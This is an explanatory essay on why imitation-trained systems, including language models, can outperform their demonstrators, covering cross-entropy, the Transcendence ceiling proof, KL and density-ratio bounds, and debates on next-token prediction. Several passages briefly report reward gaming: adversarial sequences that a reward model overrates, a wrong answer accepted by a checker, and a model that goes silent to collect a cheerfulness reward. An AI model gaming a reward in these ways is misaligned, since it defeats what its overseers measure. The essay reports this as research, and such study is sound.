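# How systems trained to imitate people come to exceed them

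## Imitation training and what counts as exceeding the demonstrators

Imitation training teaches a computer system to copy recorded behaviour. Engineers collect records of what people did in various situations, such as the moves of a million chess games or the text of billions of web pages, and adjust the system until it does roughly what they did. The language models behind chatbots start out this way, and so do many robots.

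Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models only on the games of weak chess players, and the models played better than any of those players. This is surprising because a system that learns only to copy seems limited to about the skill of whoever it copied. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this limit as a "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations, even when the imitation is perfect. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that how a mimic could outperform its expert is a common point of confusion, and answer that outperforming the expert is, by design, not the general aim. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers on learning by trial and error, have argued for systems that learn from their own experience as well as from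 human writing, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Explaining the chess result requires precise definitions of what a copy is and whom it has outperformed.

### Copying a record

The demonstrators are the people (or other sources) whose behaviour goes into the record. In the simplest case, the record is a long list of pairs, each made up of a situation and the action a demonstrator took in it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use the example of a car approaching a crossroads. The record of the driver's action is just "turn right", without the driver's reasons or any indication that the same driver might have gone left one time in five.

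From such a list the learner has to construct a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. The most direct form of imitation training, behavioural cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, gives the quantity to minimise, which in slightly simplified notation is

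$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the record, $\theta$ represents the network's adjustable numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. This formula is the cross-entropy loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave each recorded action. The loss on an action is 0 if the policy gave it probability 1, 0.69 at probability 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

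Suppose drivers passed the crossroads ten times and turned right on eight of them. A policy that gives "right" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50, and a coin-flipping policy has 0.69. A policy that gives "right" 99% has 0.93, worse than the coin, because it gave the two left turns a probability of only 1%. In general, the loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded proportions. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore pushes a policy to copy the demonstrators' actions, including their mistakes, as often as they made them.

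Language models learn by the same rule. The situation is all the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) writes the loss for pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, as the average of $-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$ over the training documents. This is the same formula as above in different notation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss directly raises the probability of only the token that the writer wrote, and that the alternatives lose probability because all the probabilities must add up to one. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish good continuations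 that nobody wrote from bad ones.

The policy that comes out of this stage alone, before any selection, search or training on a score, is the base policy.

In practice, a system trained to imitate people often does worse than its demonstrators. A cloned driving policy drifts a little and ends up where no demonstrator drove. It has no demonstrations to copy there, so it drifts further. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* mentions this gradual drift off the road as an example of compounding error. *Physical AI* concludes that a low imitation error doesn't guarantee success, which also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy meets in use.

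### Reward, value and advantage

We have not yet defined what makes an action good. Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a human expert can teach a system by demonstrating a task or by scoring the system's attempts. Imitation training needs only demonstrations, but judging how well the trained system performs requires scores. The terms for scoring come from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. The definitions here follow *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to that field.

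A reward is a number that measures how well things are going. When the car at the crossroads is delivering a parcel, for example, the reward could be 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. A trajectory is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as the car leaving the depot, turning right, sitting in traffic, and delivering the parcel at 4:55. A whole chess game or a written answer is also a trajectory. The total reward over a trajectory is its return. People often can't measure what they really want, so they use a proxy reward instead, such as the customer's star rating.

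The value of a situation is the average return from there on, if the policy keeps making the decisions. Say that the parcel arrives on time in 90% of the trips that go right and 50% of those that go left. For a policy that turns right 80% of the time, the value of standing at the crossroads is

$$V = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average action in the same situation. In symbols, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. Turning right has an advantage of $0.90 - 0.82 = +0.08$, and turning left has one of $0.50 - 0.82 = -0.32$. The average of these advantages, weighted by how often the policy takes each turn, is zero, as it is for any policy.

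A driver who always turned right would score 0.90. Cross-entropy training leads away from that driver, because the record has left turns in it.

### Better than whom?

"Better than humans" can mean at least four things, and they lie far apart.

The lowest bar is the average demonstrator, the score one would expect after picking a person from the record at random. Next comes the best single demonstrator in the data. This is the bar that Zhang and colleagues use. They write $R(f)$ for the average reward of a policy $f$ over a set of test situations, and say that a model $\hat f$ "transcends" its demonstrators $f_1, \dots, f_k$ when

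$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

The model is compared with the same person across the whole test, so it may pass and still lose to a different specialist on every question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can talk with equal competence about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. Hardly anyone has that range, though a good cryptographer may well know more about cryptography than the chatbot does.

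A third standard is the best living person at the task, who may not appear in the data at all. A model can beat every player in a record of beginners' games without being a strong chess player by human standards. The best demonstrator may also be dead, since records outlive people. This standard also depends on whether the contest covers one task or many. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at writing multi-step plans. He then had to explain that he meant any one human across many domains, such as all the businesses that hire a particular consulting firm, rather than the best planner in each domain.

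The highest bar is what people achieve together. A group can't run a hundred-metre sprint faster than its best runner, but designing an airliner takes many people. Ngo rates systems by the largest group they could beat, where a group is any $n$ people who work together on a task for a time $t$. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that outdoes eight billion people working for a year. Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 4* sets a similar threshold of intellectual feats beyond any human or collection of humans.

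Ngo's $t$ is worth keeping because a comparison with people means little unless it specifies how much time they get. A reader objected, however, that an expert's one-second answer can rest on years of earlier thought. The reply was that it would be unfair to test a machine on the very questions an expert has been studying. That seems only half right, because much of expertise consists of having already studied the questions.

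Speed and numbers are a separate matter. Keep the Future Human imagines a system that does any computer-based job at least as well as the reader, and probably much faster and more cheaply. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list efficiency among the benefits of imitation, along with the fact that the human no longer has to be there when the decision comes up. Ngo sets the number of copies aside as a question about computing power. Take an exact copy of an ordinary translator, run it a hundred times faster than the original, and start a thousand of them. Together they do the work of a hundred thousand translators, and no sentence of it is better than the original translator's. Economically this may matter more than any of the four standards, but it takes no better judgement. (A system can turn spare time into quality by drafting many answers and keeping one. Then the choosing is what needs explaining.)

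### Why a perfect copy stays below its best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues turned the intuition of a ceiling into a proof of a few lines. Write $f_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that demonstrator $i$ responds to input $x$ with output $y$. For each input in the record, one of the $k$ demonstrators, drawn at random with equal chances, supplies the output. The outputs then follow the mixture

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

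Cross-entropy is lowest when the learner's probabilities match the proportions in the record, so a learner with unlimited data and complete freedom in what it can fit ends up with exactly $\bar f$. The learner need not resemble any particular person. It behaves as if it picked a demonstrator at random before each answer and answered as that person would.

Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards:

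$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The paper's Proposition 1 is that an average can't exceed the largest number in it, and this fact is the entire proof.

For example, suppose three chess players each face a position with one winning move (reward 1), one drawing move (0.5) and one losing move (0).

| | Winning move | Drawing move | Losing move | Expected reward |
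|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Carl | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.35 |
| Perfect copy | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 |

The copy's score of 0.65 is the mean of the three demonstrators' scores. It ties with the average demonstrator, the lowest of the four standards, and is below both Ana's and Ben's scores. The copy reproduces Carl's blunders as often as they appear in the demonstrations, so it picks the losing move twice as often as Ana or Ben does. It could tie with the best demonstrator only if all three were equally good.

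The arithmetic is correct, so an imitation-trained system can beat its best demonstrator only if at least one of the premises is false.

Real records violate the premise that all demonstrators answer the same inputs. Lawyers write about law more often than cryptographers do, so the mixture leans towards the lawyers on legal questions, and one model can draw on many specialists. Abreu and colleagues drop this premise to get what they call skill selection. The model's own inputs can also differ from the demonstrators'. Someone writing a laboratory report has the instrument readings, while a model predicting the report has only the text so far, and may need more skill to predict the next number than the writer needed to record it.

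The proof also assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to be sampled. If Ana instead supplies 70% of the moves and the other two 15% each, the copy rises to 0.76, still short of her 0.85, and no other fixed shares would bring it above her score. For the copy to exceed her, the shares have to vary with the situation or the outcome. Training only on games that ended well makes them vary with the outcome, because it keeps the games from Carl's good days and discards his others. Zhang and colleagues remark that uneven sampling might make transcendence possible, but leave the analysis to later work.

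No real model achieves the exact fit, which requires unlimited data and a record in which every possible input has some chance of appearing. Zhang and colleagues admit that chess does not meet these conditions after about move 15, when a game has usually diverged from every earlier game and the model must generalise. Generalising can fail, as it does for the drifting car, but it can also succeed where every demonstrator would fail, if the model combines facts supplied by different people. Reinforcement learning abandons the exact fit by design, moving the policy away from the record and towards higher reward. Training a model on selected outputs of its own replaces the human record.

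In tasks with several steps, the exact fit also assumes that the output $y$ is the whole trajectory. Suppose a two-stage task gives a score of 1 if both stages succeed and 0 otherwise. One demonstrator always passes the first stage and fails the second, and the other does the reverse, so both score 0. A learner that reproduces their complete runs also scores 0. But a learner that considers only the current stage, and copies either demonstrator there with equal probability, outscores both. Its choice in the second stage doesn't depend on whom it copied in the first, so it passes both stages one time in four.

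The last premise is that the system draws its outputs from the probabilities it has learned. The copy in the table gives the winning move 50%, more than it gives any other. A program that used the same probabilities but always played the most likely move would win from this position every time, and so beat Ana with no further training. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within their setting, some sharpening of this kind is necessary for transcendence. Outside that setting, a system can also depart from its learned probabilities by drawing many answers and keeping the best, or by searching through the consequences of each move before playing one.

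## Ways to measure how far a system has moved from its demonstrators

A chess program trained to imitate people no longer copies its demonstrators if it always plays its most likely move. It can be far from them by one measure and close by another, so a limit on one measure can still let it move far by another.

Let $b(y)$ be the probability that the base policy produces output $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability after sharpening the policy, adding search or training it on a reward. (Both also depend on the situation, which the notation leaves out.) In the chess example, the perfect copy gave the winning, drawing and losing moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the sharpened program always plays the winning one.

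### Four kinds of bound

Under a performance ceiling, a system scores no higher than its best demonstrator, or $R(\pi) \le \max_i R(f_i)$. Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds for a perfect copy. The sharpened program exceeds the ceiling, scoring 1 to Ana's 0.85. But a system can also behave unlike its demonstrators while staying below the ceiling, as when a delivery driver cuts across a playground and still arrives late.

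A support bound prevents a policy $\pi$ from doing anything that the base policy $b$ never does. The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, so the bound requires $\pi(y) = 0$ wherever $b(y) = 0$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients, some of whom insist on a Michelin star and leave the first time they don't get one. The human agent never sends those clients to a restaurant without a star, so a replacement that kept to her support wouldn't either. They argue that when a demonstrator never does something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason for it.

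A density-ratio bound says that nothing becomes more than $C$ times likelier:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)} \le C \quad \text{for every } y.$$

For the sharpened chess program $C$ is 2, because the winning move went from 50% to 100% and the other moves became rarer. The bound also covers whole classes of outputs, since one can add up $\pi(y) \le C\,b(y)$ over all the outputs in a class. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use this to limit copying. They compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw a certain copyrighted work in training. If no output is more than $2^k$ times likelier than under the safe model, then the chance of producing something similar to that work is at most $2^k$ times the safe model's chance, which is usually tiny. (Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's outputs, have a bound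 of this type built in.)

The guarantee is only relative to the safe model. If a user pastes a novel into the prompt and asks for it back, even the safe model will reproduce it, so the bound allows the other model to reproduce it too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the bound and still enable verbatim copying.

A density-ratio bound of $C$ limits scores mainly on hard tasks. If rewards can't be negative, the new policy's average reward is at most $C$ times the base policy's. For the chess copy, which scored 0.65, a $C$ of 2 gives a limit of 1.3, which has no effect because the maximum score is 1. But if a base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a $C$ of 100 limits the new policy to at most one success in ten thousand attempts on average.

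A KL bound limits the average instead of the maximum. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)},$$

the mean logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7, and a ratio of 100 to 4.6 nats. The sharpened chess program is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats away from the copy.

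A density-ratio bound is strictly stronger than a KL bound, which is strictly stronger than a support bound. A density-ratio bound of $C$ implies a KL bound of $\ln C$, because the KL divergence is an average of the log ratio and an average can't exceed a maximum. A finite KL divergence implies a support bound because, under the definition in Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), *Fano's inequality for random variables*, the divergence is infinite if $\pi$ does something that $b$ never does.

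The order of the two policies matters. Swap them, and the chess program's 0.69 nats become infinite, since the copy sometimes plays drawing and losing moves that the program never plays. Imitation training minimises the divergence with the demonstrators in first place, which penalises a copy for leaving out things that people do. A limit with the new policy in first place penalises it for adding things. Under such a limit, as Cohen and colleagues put it for their own imitator, there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause but none that only the imitator would. (All this measures distance from the base policy, which is itself only an approximation of the real demonstrators.)

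### Why a support bound says little about language models

A support bound rules out little for a language model, because the base policy gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero. If it had many true zeros, the support bound would be the most reassuring of the behavioural limits. The model's last step, the softmax, turns token scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every finite text that the generation rules permit gets a positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. For example, a text of five hundred tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of $10^{-3000}$, but the support bound still permits a new policy to write it every time.

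Probabilities of exactly zero occur, for example, when a program blocks illegal chess moves or discards all but the most likely tokens before sampling. They disappear when that setting is turned off.

Wu and colleagues use a practical measure called "empirical support", which counts a question as within a model's reach if at least one of $n$ sampled answers passes a check. If each sample has a chance $s$ of being correct, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer is $1-(1-s)^n$. The test can therefore miss rare correct answers. If 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, we can be 95% confident only that $s$ is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. If $s$ were one in a million, more than 99% of such tests would find no correct answer, yet later training could still make correct answers common. So a claim that a model has done something its base "couldn't do" usually means that the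 base did it too rarely for anyone to notice.

### What a KL bound allows for a rare event

Suppose the base policy does something with probability $\varepsilon$, and a new policy within $D$ nats of it does the same thing with probability $p$. Gerchinovitz and colleagues derive an upper bound on $p$ in two steps.

First, sort all outputs into two bins, those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. Throwing away detail can't make two policies easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the two-bin versions is at most the original one (this is the data-processing inequality):

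$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \le D.$$

Then split the logarithms. The terms $p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ are never below $-\ln 2$, a value they reach at $p = 1/2$. The term $(1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is $p\ln(1/\varepsilon) - \ln 2 \le D$, or

$$p \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

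The rarity of the event enters only through its logarithm. That makes the guarantee much weaker than a density ratio's, as the upper limits on $p$ show:

| Probability under the base policy | Density ratio at most 100 | KL at most 1 nat | KL at most 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 25% | no limit |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 12% | 77% |
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-10}$ | 6% | 39% |
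| $10^{-100}$ | $10^{-98}$ | 0.7% | 5% |

If the density ratio between a system and its demonstrators is at most 100, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrators has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the system. A KL divergence of 10 nats allows the same event to happen most of the time. A simple bound limits its probability to 77%, and solving the two-bin inequality exactly lowers the limit only to 76%. A policy can reach 76% by raising the event's probability and scaling down all other outcomes in proportion. Making the event certain requires $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) = 13.8$ nats.

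The simple formula is too loose when $D$ is small. At $D = 0$ the two policies are identical, yet the formula allows a one-in-a-million event to happen up to 5% of the time. The exact inequality is better there, but using it to keep that event's probability to one in ten thousand requires a strict KL limit of about 0.0004 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much the average and the maximum of the log ratio can differ. The researchers used an automated search to find token sequences that a reward model, a network trained to score answers, rated highly. The chat model Llama 2 would produce the best of these with a probability of around $10^{-582}$. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence of only 13.35 nats from it, although the density ratio for that sequence would be about $10^{580}$.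 The average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Vyas and colleagues prove that a KL bound limits the probability of events much as a density-ratio bound does if the log ratio stays near its average on almost all outputs. This policy doesn't meet that condition, because its log ratio is near zero on 99% of outputs and very large on the rest.

A KL bound doesn't necessarily cap the average score either. Suppose a base policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring a million points. Raising that chance to one in ten thousand adds 100 points to the average, with a KL of about 0.002 nats. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge score falls off more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. With light tails, a KL bound does cap the average.

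KL still does better than some alternatives. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, regardless of where it went, so a limit of 1% lets a policy do, 1% of the time, something the base never does. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy maximises reward under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions gain probability. This is a problem if the reward is a flawed proxy.

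### Per step or over the whole trajectory

These numbers mean little unless one knows whether $y$ is a single move or a whole game, one token or a whole answer. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratios multiply too. If each step can become $C$ times as likely, a trajectory of $T$ steps can become $C^T$ times as likely.

Suppose a base policy chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin, 50 times in a row, and a new policy always chooses left. No single choice is more than twice as likely as before, and an observer who checked the choices one at a time would see only things the base policy does constantly. But the base policy goes left 50 times in a row about once in $10^{15}$ attempts ($2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$), and the new policy does it every time. Similarly, if each choice were between two plausible chess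 moves, one slightly better, a policy that always picked the better move would play a game made of ordinary human moves that the base policy would almost never play from beginning to end. To keep the probability ratio between the two policies within 100 over all 50 choices, the ratio at each step would have to stay within about 1.1.

Logarithms turn the product of step probabilities into a sum, so the KL divergence over a whole trajectory is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 500-token answer, which is enough to raise an event's probability from $2 \times 10^{-22}$ to 1.

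Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to think in terms of total KL for this reason. In their experiment, a model played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and was rewarded for cheerful student replies. Its total KL budget was 20 nats, an average of less than 0.1 nats per token. The model used much of that budget in its first few turns to switch to saying nothing, and staying silent afterward added almost no KL. A per-token average would have hidden the switch, and a longer conversation would have made that average even lower.

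A large KL divergence can also come from many small mismatches, so it needn't indicate a serious departure from the demonstrators. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence between the training data and the trained model grew in proportion to sequence length. The "coverage profile", the share of sequences for which the density ratio exceeds some number $N$, didn't depend on length. KL is the mean of the log ratio and the coverage profile describes its tail, so one can change without the other changing. KL does limit the coverage profile, which is at most $\mathrm{KL}/(\ln N - 1)$ for $N$ above $e$.

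### The best trade between reward and KL

Many training methods use a KL penalty in place of a fixed limit. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of one nat in units of reward. The best policy has a simple formula. Put both terms under one sum and write the reward as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

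$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator isn't a policy yet, because its values don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total $Z = \sum_y b(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. It multiplies each probability by the exponential of the reward and rescales.

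For the perfect copy in the chess position, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Winning move | Drawing move | Losing move | Expected reward | KL from the copy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

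At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy already beats Ana's 0.85. It has moved 0.19 nats from the copy, no move has become even twice as likely, and it plays only moves that the three players played. So a system can exceed the performance ceiling while staying close to its base policy by all three behavioural measures.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and outputs that had zero probability still have zero. If the rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the formula also bounds the density ratio, so no output can become more than $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

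The exponential makes the effect on rare outputs abrupt. Wu and colleagues work out the case where an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the notation used here, a base policy that is right with probability $c$ becomes right with probability

$$\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

If $c$ is one in a million, the new policy is right 2% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when it is 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

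## Why predicting human text can take more than human ability

Limits on how far a system moves from its base policy don't restrict the skills the base policy gains from imitation training. Those skills can exceed the ones the writers used. In the laboratory report, for example, a model has to predict readings that the writer only had to copy down.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, set out to refute the idea that a model trained on internet text can get no smarter than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks the reader to picture a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.)

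Suppose a writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8051, 83, 97". The model reads from left to right, so it has to predict 83 after seeing only 8051. That requires factoring 8051, which is much harder than the multiplication the writer did. There are 24 primes small enough to be the lesser factor of 8051. A model that can't factor and gives each of them equal probability has a loss of $\ln 24 \approx 3.2$ on that number, while a model that can factor has a loss of 0. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding skill well beyond what the writer used. Yudkowsky uses this example to show that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it, though he doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers.

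Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend a week on an essay, while a GPT computes each prediction in a fixed number of steps, one per layer. Someone making up nonsense words can write anything, while the predictor has to guess the particular words they chose.

A model must also predict text from millions of writers, which means working out from a few lines what kind of writer produced them. *Implications of predicting the next token*, a 2026 essay, compares the model's task to GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a random street and guess where in the world it is. The essay points out that a typo carries information about the author's keyboard layout, which helps in predicting the next typo. A person writing in their own style on their own keyboard doesn't need to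 make such inferences.

Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if GPTs came to think the way humans do.

### What the replies dispute

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the task can require more than human ability but rejected the comparison with being human. He replied that brains predict too, since they work partly by anticipating sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. He argued that neither people nor GPTs come close, so the differences between them lie in the data they predict, their design and their resources. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a weaker reading of his claim, that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task well.

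Kulveit's other objection, which seems more serious, is that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what its objective would reward. People have a strong incentive to predict lottery numbers, but they can't. Another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned anything remarkable.

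Kulveit also doubted that the model's thinking must be alien. Running the same faulty process is often the way to predict somebody's systematic mistakes that takes the least computation, so limited resources could push a model towards human ways of thinking, at least in places.

A pseudonymous writer called Janus offers a rival description, in which language models are simulators. A program that predicts the weather an hour ahead can simulate a week by feeding its own forecasts back in, and a language model can do the same with text. What it simulates depends on the text so far. *Implications of predicting the next token* describes a player of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, who could make a Vietnam-era helicopter appear in any story by calling for "the chopper", because the phrase made a war story the most likely kind of document. On this view, a character may be much less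 capable than the model that produces it. Yudkowsky rejects the label "simulator" because he thinks it is harder to work out exactly who is talking than to talk like them afterward. Still, Janus also didn't believe that human ability is a ceiling, and held that what a model can learn depends on the world behind all the texts together, not on the best text among them.

The training task doesn't determine what goes on inside the model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training to evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic.

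Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, turned this into an empirical question in a 2023 comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting it. One could ask a model directly for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict how a person would reason step by step about that outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected such copying to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks until they became far better predictors. Ability that comes from copying human reasoning would presumably stay closer to the human level than ability that arises in order to predict.

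### Why the loss never reaches zero

Let $h(y)$ be the true probability that a text of a given kind continues with token $y$, and $p(y)$ the model's probability. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\ln p(y)] = H(h) + \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,p), \qquad H(h) = -\sum_y h(y)\ln h(y).$$

The KL term measures the model's error and is zero for a perfect predictor. The entropy $H(h)$ doesn't depend on the model, so no model, however intelligent, can get the loss below it. For the driver who turns right eight times out of ten, the entropy is 0.50, which is also the loss of the perfect copy.

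The floor can fall if the record contains more information. If the driver turns left whenever the radio reports a traffic jam, and the record includes the radio reports, nothing random remains and the floor is zero. Conversely, a model that sees only one excerpt of a novel may have to predict the name of a character last mentioned before the excerpt began, and it can do no better than a well-calibrated guess.

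The lowest possible prediction error on the list of primes is zero, because the product determines the factors. But nobody knows a practical way to find prime factors that are hundreds of digits long, so they are effectively random to a predictor. The same problem arises when a web page prints a hash before the text it was computed from, because a hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but infeasible to reverse.

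Training also puts little pressure on a model to perfect rare skills. If one token in a billion is a factor like 83, mastering such factors lowers the average loss by about three billionths of a nat. A model of limited size can lower its loss more by using its capacity for something more common. The optimum of the objective is far above human ability, but we have to measure how close actual training has come to it.

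### People against models at prediction

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They built a website where players guessed each token in a random stretch of web text before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3 got 56%. A model with 125 million adjustable numbers, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

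Some of the gap arose because players had to guess fragments of words. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second game was designed to estimate people's loss. Nobody can enter probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players saw just two candidates, the real next token and one from a small model, and chose how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, the researchers estimated that people predict worse than GPT-2 small, the weakest model in its family. The estimate is rough, and players who are bad at expressing their confidence as a probability score worse.

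People nonetheless wrote more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still be bad at planning, and that the models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge.

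Reading times support the point about knowledge. People slow down at words they didn't expect, and for years the models that predicted text better also predicted these slowdowns better. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that in studies from around 2022 on, the better text predictors were worse at predicting the slowdowns. Newer models easily predict some words that readers find hard, such as "Tupelo" in a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also have access to all the earlier words of a text, and when a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities near one, which people can't do.

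The evidence for these causes is partly correlational. If Oh and Linzen are right, though, much of models' superhuman ability to predict text comes from superhuman memory and doesn't require reconstructing anyone's thoughts.

Predicting the results of new experiments takes more than recall. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the result in a copy of each, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases". They kept the background and methods the same. Experts had to pick the real abstract. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token.

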